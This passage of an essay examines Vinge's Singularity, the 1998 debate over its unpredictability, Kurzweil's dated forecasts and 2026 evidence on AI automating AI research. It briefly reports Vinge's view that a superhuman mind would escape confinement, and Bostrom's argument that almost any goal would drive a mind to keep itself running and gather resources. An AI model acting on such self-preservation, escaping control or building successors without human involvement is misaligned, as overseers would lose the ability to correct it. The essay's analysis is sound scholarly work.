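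The last step is also hasty, because giving up a model need not leave people unable to predict. When physicists replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, they could predict the orbit of Mercury better than before. Many models also don't depend on human intelligence. Carbon dioxide from coal, for example, would warm the Earth as Arrhenius described no matter what kind of mind decided to burn the coal.

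Vinge himself made several predictions about the period after the Singularity. He thought nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, each of their hours would give it over a century to plan an escape. He also thought that humans might go extinct, that a world run by superhuman minds would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, and that people might be able to live as long as the universe. These are conjectures, but he could not have offered them as plausible if that period were completely unknowable.

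### The black hole

Vinge took his metaphor from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which gives an infinite density at the centre of a black hole. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes this kind of singularity as a point where an equation stops giving physically meaningful results. The event horizon surrounds it, and people outside can't see in because not even light can escape across this boundary. *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article, explains that Vinge was comparing our inability to predict what follows superintelligence with the failure of physics at the singularity beyond the horizon.

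By "singularity", Vinge meant a place where a simple, smooth model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is a much milder claim than "unknowable", because it implies that what lies beyond that place can still be described. The name also suggests that something becomes infinite. Vinge later said that he had certainly not meant this, and that it was probably the term's greatest weakness.

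A second difference is that physicists can use relativity to calculate where the limit to prediction lies. The horizon of a black hole as heavy as the Sun, for example, is about 3 km from its centre. Vinge had no comparable theory of human affairs for calculating when forecasts would fail. Astronomers can also predict how stars near a black hole will move without seeing inside it, because they need to know only its mass, spin and electric charge. If the comparison were exact, it would suggest that people can make good predictions about a system's effects on them while ignorant of its most important part.

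At a conference in 1982, the roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because people who took part in the change would find it smooth. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, as Vinge recalled in a 2008 interview that *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) published after Vinge's death. If people became more intelligent as technology advanced, they might never reach a point where they stopped understanding it. Similarly, someone who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon.

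Vinge accepted that this could make the problem moot, but he doubted that "people" would be the right word for those on the curve. An embryo grows smoothly into a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo has simply come to see further. In any case, Moravec's point offers little help to planners in 2026, who don't have the improved brains that might let someone in 2060 understand 2070.

### Giving ignorance a cause and a date

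Jevons missed the rise of oil and Strauss misjudged the price of electricity, though both were forecasting a world shaped only by human minds. A general sceptic would say that the long-run future has always been hard to predict. Vinge claims more specifically that superhuman minds will make prediction fail, and he estimates roughly when.

Treating the Singularity as a limit to prediction has some advantages. Planners can use it to identify forecasts to distrust, namely those that assume people will still be in charge of progress after a certain date. It also led Vinge to name signs that the date was approaching, which general scepticism about the future does not provide. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, and radical ideas to spread and become commonplace ever faster.

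The disadvantage of placing the limit to prediction at one date is that the period before it seems more predictable than it is. Alexander Chislenko, a software researcher who commented on Vinge's idea, pointed out that most people already found the development of civilisation unpredictable, so for them the Singularity had arrived. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) recalled a conference audience member who thought that one version of the Singularity had happened centuries ago.

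In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising it "within thirty years" for thirty years. Vinge still thought the range reasonable in a 2003 note, which appears in the essay's later printing, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). The range ends in about four years. If greater-than-human intelligence hasn't arrived by then, nobody will be able to measure how badly he did, because he never said how surprised he would be.

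His argument also depends on an ordinary long-range technological forecast, in which he extended a trend in computer hardware and inferred what people would be able to do with it. Anyone who dismisses forecasts about 2050 because of the Singularity is therefore relying on a forecast about 2030.

### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought people talked about the Singularity constantly but rarely examined it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he describes inviting 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, though not Good. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology.

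Most of the critics discussed here accepted that machines might match human intelligence, but objected to Vinge's claim that the results would be unknowable. He was used to critics who doubted that machines could ever get that far.

#### Bostrom on steering

Bostrom began by separating three claims that people had treated as one: that technological change will become extremely fast, that people will create superintelligence (minds far better than the best human minds in practically every field), and that nobody can predict what will happen afterwards. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether they were all part of his definition of the Singularity, and so whether there would have been a Singularity if the first two came true and the third did not. Bostrom thought this was only a question about words, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

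He called the third claim very strong because it implies that we not only don't know what will happen after the Singularity, but can't know. Someone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since she could not tell how her actions would affect what came after.

This does not prove the claim false, since we may be unable to steer. Even a believer might want to delay the Singularity, to enjoy a few more decades that she understands. But the argument counts against Vinge, who wanted people to steer. In 1993 he compared the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can set off, and said that people were free to choose the starting conditions. In his 2003 notes he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which superhuman minds take control within a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff that lasts decades or more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would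 leave much more room for planning and experiment, but planning would be pointless if nobody could know anything about the period being planned for.

Bostrom then offered a way to predict what would come afterwards. People will build the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values. It will have very powerful technology, so it can make the world fit those values. A forecaster therefore needs to work out what its builders will want. There might be only a few plausible answers, and Bostrom suggested that each would lead the world to a different outcome.

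He mentioned several difficulties himself. The builders might make a serious mistake and produce a mind with values they never intended. Even if they made no mistake, it could be hard to calculate what kind of world would best satisfy the mind's values, or to imagine living in it.

The first difficulty has turned out to be larger than Bostrom suggested in 1998. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he treated giving a machine the right values as a hard, unsolved problem. His argument also assumes that one group's values will win, as Russell did when he expected officials to control reproduction. If many people build or direct superhuman minds, the result may depend on how those minds compete and bargain, and may not be what any of the builders wanted. Bostrom's method works best when there is only one builder, who is careful and has precise goals.

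His most definite forecast, which did not depend on anyone's values, was that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers have seen no sign of such an expansion by another civilisation. Either none has started near enough and early enough to reach us, or the forecast is wrong. Vinge had suggested that older civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with.

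#### Hanson's fog

Hanson agreed that new kinds of minds might make the future harder to see. But he thought our view would fade into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, with "no sharp horizon". He also rejected the comparison with goldfish that Vinge liked to use. Goldfish can't understand people, he argued, because they don't seem capable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly and have language and several sciences of the mind, so they can understand much about minds more capable than their own. He saw little reason to think we couldn't understand new concepts if someone explained them to us.

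Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. It is a good reply to the claim that people could never understand superhuman minds, but a forecaster needs to understand them in advance. Jevons could have understood a nuclear power station if someone had explained it to him, but nobody in 1865 could have done so, and his ability to follow an explanation didn't help his forecast.

In practice, a wall and a fog may affect forecasts in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster believes in the wall and thinks it equally likely to come at any time between 2005 and 2030. In 2004, she would put the chance that 2010 lies beyond the wall at 20%, rising to 60% for 2020 and 100% for 2030. Her confidence in her forecasts would fall gradually for later dates, even though she expected a sudden change. The two views differ more in their implications for what to do next. Hanson complained that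 the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the subject beyond a certain point, and that some of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that even when the future is unpredictable, people can judge some outcomes more likely than others and rule some out entirely. The result of the 1996 American presidential election was uncertain in advance, but nobody thought Bill Clinton and Bob Dole equally likely to win. As for ruling outcomes out, relativity gives good reason to think that no mind, however intelligent, will send a signal faster than light. Vinge agreed that some clear goals would remain out of reach. These exclusions are probably the safest predictions anyone made in the debate, although few of them would help a government decide what to do.

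#### Finney's butterfly

In posts collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney took the comparison with animals more seriously than Hanson did. He argued that an insect's instincts amount to a simple model of the world. Since an insect probably understands nothing, it makes more sense to ask how well this model works around people than whether the insect understands them. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which is right as far as it goes, because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches do even better, and live very well off people without knowing anything about their thoughts. In the same way, people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds.

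The argument shows that a creature can predict something about a much more intelligent one, but it gives less reason to think that the creature can predict enough to survive. A monarch butterfly may dodge every net and still have nowhere to lay its eggs because farmers have sprayed the milkweed that its caterpillars eat. The butterfly's instincts do not represent herbicide. Finney said that insects' models capture the aspects of human behaviour that the insects "care about", but their survival can depend on other aspects.

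His examples are also mostly species that have done well. Natural selection fitted them to life near people over many generations, and animals that had less time often did worse. The dodo had no fear of sailors and was extinct within about a century of their arrival. Vinge told Orban that even Stone Age hunters must have seemed unnaturally quick and adaptable to the animals around them. If superhuman minds changed the world as fast as he feared, people's instincts would have no more time to adapt than the dodo's did, though people, unlike the dodo, could reason about the danger beforehand.

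### What Vinge kept

During the debate, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then become "qualitatively less understandable" than it had been in the past. He had told the writer Kevin Kelly something much stronger, that after the Singularity "things are completely unknowable" (Elon University, citing Kelly). The weaker claim doesn't specify how much less people would understand, so almost everyone in the debate could have accepted it.

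Hanson was exasperated because he had hoped to test a specific theory, and Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), Hanson argued that the radical part of the theory was its timing. Most people accept that minds very different from ours might transform the world over a billion years. Vinge suggested that this transformation could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine, and Hanson thought Vinge had never properly defended that claim.

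Vinge said that his intuition still favoured the strong version, though he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He described a superhuman mind whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but which had extraordinarily good intuition because it could draw on vast unconscious processing. People might find such a mind fairly easy to imagine. But ten years later he told Orban that he was probably still "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than most people.

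He was also unsure that there would be a Singularity at all. In September 1998, he ranked a very hard takeoff from widely distributed computing as the most likely possibility. He ranked no Singularity second, because programmers would never learn to manage very complex software.

Part of the trouble was that people used "Singularity" for several ideas. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, distinguished three. In a "transcension", people change into something completely different and unknowable. At an "inflexion point", progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down. A "prediction horizon" is a date after which we can no longer predict or understand much of what happens. Sandberg thought the first idea was the most dangerous because people used it to end discussion, much as a believer might by calling something the will of God.

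| Whose idea | What defines it | Is unpredictability part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, according to Ulam | Progress so fast that human affairs cannot continue as we know them | Not clearly |
| Good's "intelligence explosion" | Machines that design better machines | No |
| Vinge in 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Yes, since the old models fail |
| Vinge in 1998 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Only in part, since progress becomes less understandable |
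| Sandberg's inflexion point | Progress begins to slow down | No |
| Sandberg's prediction horizon | The limit of what an observer can foresee | Yes |

A prediction horizon depends on the observer. Michael Lorrey, another member of the email list, argued that it recedes as people advance, so nobody ever reaches it. If the Singularity is defined as this horizon, it must exist but can never happen. An inflexion point would be almost the opposite of what Good predicted.

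Later writers have mostly dropped unpredictability from the idea of a singularity. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Ray Kurzweil uses the word for a transition that he thinks he can date by extending trends. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) began by listing popular claims about the Singularity that they would not defend, so that readers would not blame them for other people's forecasts.

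### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, took one of the most radical positions in the 1998 debate, arguing that evolution, game theory and even familiar physics would be no guide to life after the Singularity. In essays from 2008, he argued more usefully that someone can predict what an intelligent being will achieve without predicting its actions.

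His main example was chess. Suppose a good club player faces the world champion. If she could predict his every move, she could choose those moves herself and play as well as he does. She doesn't play that well, so she can't predict all his moves, but she can be nearly certain that he will win.

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *d* points, his expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, is

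1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 91%, and one rated 800 points above has an expected score of 99%. A gap of 800 points is roughly that between a good club player, at 2000, and the best players in the world, at a little over 2800. If the club player has an even chance of guessing each of a top player's moves, her chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion. As the gap between two players grows, the stronger player's moves generally become harder for the weaker one to predict, while the result becomes easier to predict. Vinge was therefore right that people could not know exactly what a much more intelligent mind would do, but wrong to infer that they could know nothing about the outcome. He himself predicted that a superhuman mind would escape from confinement, without claiming to know how.

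Bostrom's example of a traveller whose arrival is easier to predict than her route is hard to apply to technology in general. But it fits a very capable mind with fixed goals better, because such a mind would have something like a destination.

The forecast depends on knowing those goals. Everyone at a tournament knows that the champion wants to win. But if he is playing his six-year-old daughter, he may be trying just as skilfully to lose, and a spectator who relied on his rating would bet on the wrong person. There are no rules from which we could learn what a superhuman mind would want. Bostrom proposed finding out from the people who build it, but that again raises the question of whether they can give it the values they intend.

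Skill also has to be enough to decide the result. A champion who starts without his queen will probably lose to a good club player. The philosopher Max More raised a similar objection in 1998, arguing that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and people's cooperation before it could change much. These take time however fast it thinks. Chess players know what each side has at the start of a game, but a forecaster would have to guess what resources a superhuman mind could get.

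Some predictions require little knowledge of goals. A strong chess player normally protects her queen because a queen is useful in nearly any plan. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any goal would give a mind reasons to keep itself running and to acquire resources. His forecast of expansion through space fits this reasoning, since matter and energy are useful for most purposes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from similar premises and predict that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, though they do not claim to know how. Their prediction depends on the AI having goals that conflict with human survival and being very good at achieving them, and critics dispute both claims.

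Even when we know a mind's goals, a correct forecast of the outcome can leave out what people most need to know. Suppose a superhuman mind wants to eradicate malaria and has the means to do it. A forecaster can predict that malaria will disappear, but not whether the mind will use a vaccine, alter the mosquitoes, drain the wetlands where they breed or move everyone out of the tropics. The choice of method would matter to a family that farms beside one of those wetlands.

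## The Singularity as a dated forecast, and where it stands in 2026

Vinge thought superhuman minds would end most forecasting, but the American inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks forecasters can use trends to predict what happens after such minds appear. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and he later dated the Singularity to 2045. Because 2009 and 2019 have passed, people can check how well his method has worked so far.

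### How Kurzweil gets his dates

Kurzweil built a reading machine for the blind and several speech-recognition systems. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says he began collecting data on technology about thirty years earlier because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. He found that the computing power a dollar could buy had grown at least exponentially since the American census of 1890, the first to use machines for counting. Two world wars and the Great Depression did not visibly change the trend. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and says it happens because engineers always use the latest technology to make the next. He does not claim to know which company or product will succeed.

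To get from cheap computing to a date, he reasoned roughly as follows in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005):

1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains perform about 10²⁶.
2. If the trend continues, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by the mid-2040s.
3. People will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The machines they add in one year will have a billion times the power of all human brains.

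Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence much earlier, by 2029, after scientists had worked out how the brain produces it. He has bet the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine will pass as human by then. The rules are demanding, since each judge interviews every candidate for two hours.

The arithmetic is simple, but it covers only hardware. Chislenko pointed out in 1998 that if programmers can model only an insect's mind, a computer a million times faster will let them run many insect minds very quickly, but won't give them a more intelligent one. Kurzweil answered that brain research would supply the software. Developers instead trained the language models of the 2020s mainly on text. If a machine passes Kapor's test by 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, he will still have been largely wrong about how it would be achieved.

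### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil has scored his predictions for 2009 twice, and other people have scored them several times.

| Scorer | Year predicted | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
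| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The first volunteers worked for Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He later used the same book as one of five case studies in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. The 2019 figures come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

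Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Kurzweil had predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. When critics called this false, he replied that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had also written that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he defended this by pointing to the stacked chips in image sensors. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the journalist John Rennie objected that these were still a niche product. A 2008 market survey forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory semiconductor market by 2015.

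Kurzweil also counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if he expects it to come true within a few years. This standard conflicts with his reason for forecasting, though it would be reasonable for a historian. He told Fortune (2017) that "timing is important to everything", and an inventor who launched a product several years too early on his advice could have gone bankrupt. He did name one clear failure to Fortune, his prediction that people would have self-driving cars by 2009.

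The scores also depend on how the scorer divides a book into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys, though local roads would remain mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. A scorer who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have counted one error and no successes. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested that some volunteers might not have known how far the newest technology had spread, which would have made them too harsh.

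A correct prediction may deserve little credit if what it describes was already happening. Kurzweil's admirers often mention that he foresaw in 1990 that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks. Rennie replies that the French were already doing so, and that in 1987 they had nearly three million terminals for looking up telephone numbers and chatting with strangers.

Kurzweil probably got 30 to 40% of his predictions for 2009 right, if his words are read in their ordinary sense. This is a respectable score for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, and similar to Arthur C. Clarke's over longer periods. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. Many of the failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that the caller might seem to be in the room. Another reader of Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil did better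 on software than on hardware or biology. That would be mildly encouraging for his 2029 forecast, but less so for his hope of ending ageing.

### Objections to the trend lines

The scores do not directly test the trends that Kurzweil relies on. Bostrom raised three objections to his use of them.

The first objection is that the trends may stop. Kurzweil replies that when one method reaches its limits, engineers find another. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they turned to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. He counts Moore's law, the doubling of components on a chip about every two years, as the fifth such method. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he extended his graph of computing power and kept both dates, 2029 and 2045. His record on this point is good, since people have predicted the end of cheap computing many times. But the arrival of new methods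 is also a trend that can stop, as it did for airliners after the jet engine.

Bostrom's second objection is that Kurzweil picked fast-growing fields. Economic growth, which reflects every innovation in proportion to its economic importance, has been much slower than the growth of computing power. Kurzweil answers that his law covers only information technologies, so the fact that razors went from one blade to two and then four is no reason to expect eight. He thinks other fields will speed up as they become information technologies, and that medicine became one when scientists sequenced the human genome. In his 2024 book, he expects food, clothing and energy to become information technologies too.

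Medicine is a fair test, and so far the result is poor. The cost of reading DNA has fallen enormously, but the number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Much of that decline came before reading DNA was cheap, and it seems to have levelled off since. Still, computers can shorten the search for a promising molecule more easily than the testing that follows, because a company must give the drug to patients and wait to see what happens.

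The third objection is that the forecast implies progress should now be vastly faster than it was in the nineteenth century, and it is not obvious that it is. The historian Vaclav Smil considers the 1880s, which brought the first public power stations and the petrol-driven car, the most innovative decade ever. Kurzweil's graph of turning points in evolution and history shows them coming closer together, and he infers from it that the rate of major change doubles every decade. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, explains why such graphs are weak evidence. People know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, and it is easy to choose events that fit. Theodore Modis, who collected the turning points Kurzweil used, fitted an S-shaped curve to them and concluded that growth in complexity was about halfway through and would slow down.

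Chislenko thought such mistakes followed a pattern. People first extrapolated population, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Each time they chose the quantity that was growing most impressively, often just before it peaked, and all of history seemed to lead up to it. He compared this to calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

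This explains much about von Foerster and Strauss, but it fits Kurzweil less well. He has followed the price of computing for over forty years, and it has kept falling in the 28 years since Chislenko wrote. Bostrom also observed that the expected date of the Singularity had moved later by about a year every year since Good wrote. That is true of the field, but Kurzweil has not changed his date since 2005.

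### When improvements outrun their difficulty

Kurzweil expects technology in general to accelerate steadily. Good and Vinge expected a more abrupt intelligence explosion. Bostrom points out that feedback, in which smarter machines design still smarter ones, would not be enough to produce an explosion, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. An explosion also requires each gain in ability to be larger than the rise in difficulty of the next gain.

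Suppose each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next improvement is 1.2 times as hard. If the first takes a year, the second takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 of a year, and the third takes 0.64 of a year. Each takes a fifth less time than the one before, so the total never exceeds five years, however many improvements there are.

| Each step is harder than the last by a factor of | Second step | Fifth step | First ten steps together |
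|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 years | 0.4 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.5 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.8 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years | 26 years |

Only the first row shows an explosion. Research speed grows exponentially in the second row and more slowly in the third. But after ten steps research is 58 times as fast in every row, so even the slowest case would transform science within a generation. The difficulty may not rise by the same factor at each step. A few easy steps followed by hard ones would produce a burst of progress and then a slowdown.

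Sandberg found the same division in economists' models of knowledge. If *X* is the stock of knowledge and *g* is a constant, many of these models come down to

d*X*/d*t* = *gX*^φ

When φ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially, and when it is less than 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates. When φ is even slightly more than 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's population equation does. Sandberg concludes that small increasing returns are enough to produce radical growth, but like Roodman, he does not take the infinity literally.

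In Kurzweil's own equations, knowledge stays finite at every date. He assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to itself, multiplied by computing resources that grow at a steady exponential rate. Knowledge then grows as exp(*Ce*^(*ct*)), where *C* and *c* are constants, which is faster than any exponential. Sandberg asks why the resources should grow only at a steady rate when better knowledge would presumably help people produce more of them. With that feedback, knowledge in the model reaches infinity at a finite date. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify a φ greater than 1.

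Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, published a model in 1985 that gives rough times for the process. It starts when machines are about as good as human computer scientists. It assumes that the price-performance of computing then doubles every four years with a community of the original size, and faster as machines join the community. With heavy spending on machines, the model reaches infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, a little over 21. Spending therefore matters less than one might expect. The model leaves out any increase in the difficulty of further progress, which is the main point in dispute.

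Sandberg thinks that people who believe in a singularity are more likely to fit models that contain one. He also noticed that hardly anyone had modelled in detail how an intelligence explosion would work. The models are useful for showing what has to be true, but they cannot supply the value of φ.

### Thorstad's case against

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence points to slower growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then keep improving at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

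Thorstad begins by arguing that claims of explosive growth in machine intelligence need very strong evidence, and he finds little. In one of Bostrom's examples from *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom supported this example by supposing that machines had doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort to improve them stayed constant. But between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law grew to 18 times its earlier level. Chalmers supported the idea of an explosion by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than other people, yet he designed a computer while they designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the start of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available.

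The growing effort that chip research requires is good evidence that ideas become harder to find, but it does not show that they become harder fast enough to prevent an explosion. Moore's law implies about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If 21 doublings made research 18 times as hard, each was only about 14% harder than the one before. An explosion would require each doubling of chip capacity to speed up chip research by more than 14%. That could well happen if computers did the research, but it hardly happened while people did it, because faster chips did not make people think faster.

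Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a programmer eliminates nine-tenths of a program's running time but cannot speed up the rest, the program runs only ten times as fast. Research on AI also needs factories, electricity and experiments that take time. He is surely right that some of these would slow the process. A defender can reply that a tenfold increase is already enormous, and that researchers would turn their attention to whatever was holding them up. This reply is better support for a period of very fast progress than for infinite progress in 18 months.

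He also mentions physical limits. The smallest transistors are about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power runs through them. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is evidently possible on far less power than a data centre uses.

His last argument is that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. Ratings in chess and Go, for example, have risen by roughly equal amounts each time computing power has multiplied by the same factor. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale, since a steady rise in chess rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of performance that grows exponentially and says that nobody has supplied one, though a serious candidate has appeared since he wrote.

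### The evidence of 2026

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this at about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). By early 2026 the best systems had reached at least 12 hours. The figure had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

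This is the exponential measure Thorstad asked for, but an explosion requires more than a constant doubling time. The doubling time has to keep shrinking because machines are doing the research. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from the companies that sell them. In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work.

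Anthropic also reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster, well short of a doubling. Cunningham and colleagues similarly concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough for an explosion.

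Two studies also suggest that the remaining work is the hard part. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. According to MIT Sloan, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, so writing code was evidently not the only thing that delayed releases.

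The feedback could still become stronger. If Claude's share of the work rose from 26% to 90%, the same arithmetic would make research ten times as fast. In September, over twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in some of the paper's explicitly tentative extrapolations, AI automates months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Whether the feedback becomes strong may depend on how difficult the last tenth of the work is, which nobody has measured.

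### Fast and slow forecasts

The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, an AI system outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. The group presented this as one plausible course of events, and in late 2025 it pushed its estimate for the full automation of programming about three years later. According to The Decoder, Clark told an interviewer in May 2026 that he gave a 60% chance to AI building its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028.

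The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict, and its panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

| Forecaster | What arrives | Date | Condition or chance |
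|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI that outperforms the best programmers, then superintelligence | 2027 | One scenario, since moved back |
| Clark | AI that builds its successor unaided | by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Kurzweil | A machine that passes as human | by 2029 | Trends continue |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Trends continue |
| Institute's experts | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | Median, if it happens before 2100 |

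The forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different things. An AI could automate programming in 2028 and still be worse than most barristers or head teachers at their jobs. The panel's date of 2050 also assumes that general intelligence will arrive before 2100. The median panel member gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of it arriving by 2050 is only about 40%.

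Neither side's record justifies much confidence. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back within a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on tests of AI. Since the outcome depends heavily on how fast the difficulty rises, a wide range of dates seems more sensible than any single date.

### What the dates leave out

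All these forecasts address only the earliest questions about a capability, when it will exist and who might develop it. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 show that answering those questions can still leave us far from knowing how people will use it. He expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to be remote. The technology was ready by 2019, but people mostly preferred to meet in person. A pandemic made the prediction come true in many countries a year later, but it largely stopped being true afterward.

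Thorstad quotes Kurzweil's expectation that after the Singularity people will reverse ageing and illness, stop pollution, and solve hunger and poverty. Reversing ageing depends mostly on technical capability, so a forecast of powerful technology is directly relevant to it. But the world already grows enough food for everyone. People go hungry because of wars, low incomes and bad governments, which a machine that designs better crops would not necessarily change.

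Kurzweil also expects people to connect their brains to computers from the 2030s and to merge with AI. If they did, the technology would change the people who judge it, as happens to Haldane's undergraduate.

Sandberg describes a model by the economist Hanson in which machines at first help workers, raising demand for their skills. Once machines become cheap enough to replace people, wages fall along with the price of computers, while the economy doubles in months instead of years. People then become rich or poor depending on whether they keep their share of the capital, such as stock in the companies that own the machines. Someone who lives on rents and dividends could do very well in the same year that a nurse or an accountant lost everything, so a forecaster who predicted the year correctly would still not know how many people would gain and how many would lose.

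## General reasons why such predictions fail, and what can still be foreseen

Jevons could not have allowed for nuclear power in 1865, because nobody discovered fission until 1938. Karl Popper thought our ignorance of future discoveries makes it impossible to predict the course of history. Forecasts also go wrong when nobody discovers anything new, though people can still foresee some things.

### Popper's argument

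Popper summed up his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no science of history that predicts revolutions as physics predicts eclipses.

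Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that social science should predict history and can do so by finding its laws or trends. His main target was Marxism, which had attracted him for a time. He later described the trap he saw in it, in a passage Masrani quotes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Popper thought that anyone who believes science has proved that socialism must come will feel obliged to help bring it about, and will blame those who resist for the deaths on the way.

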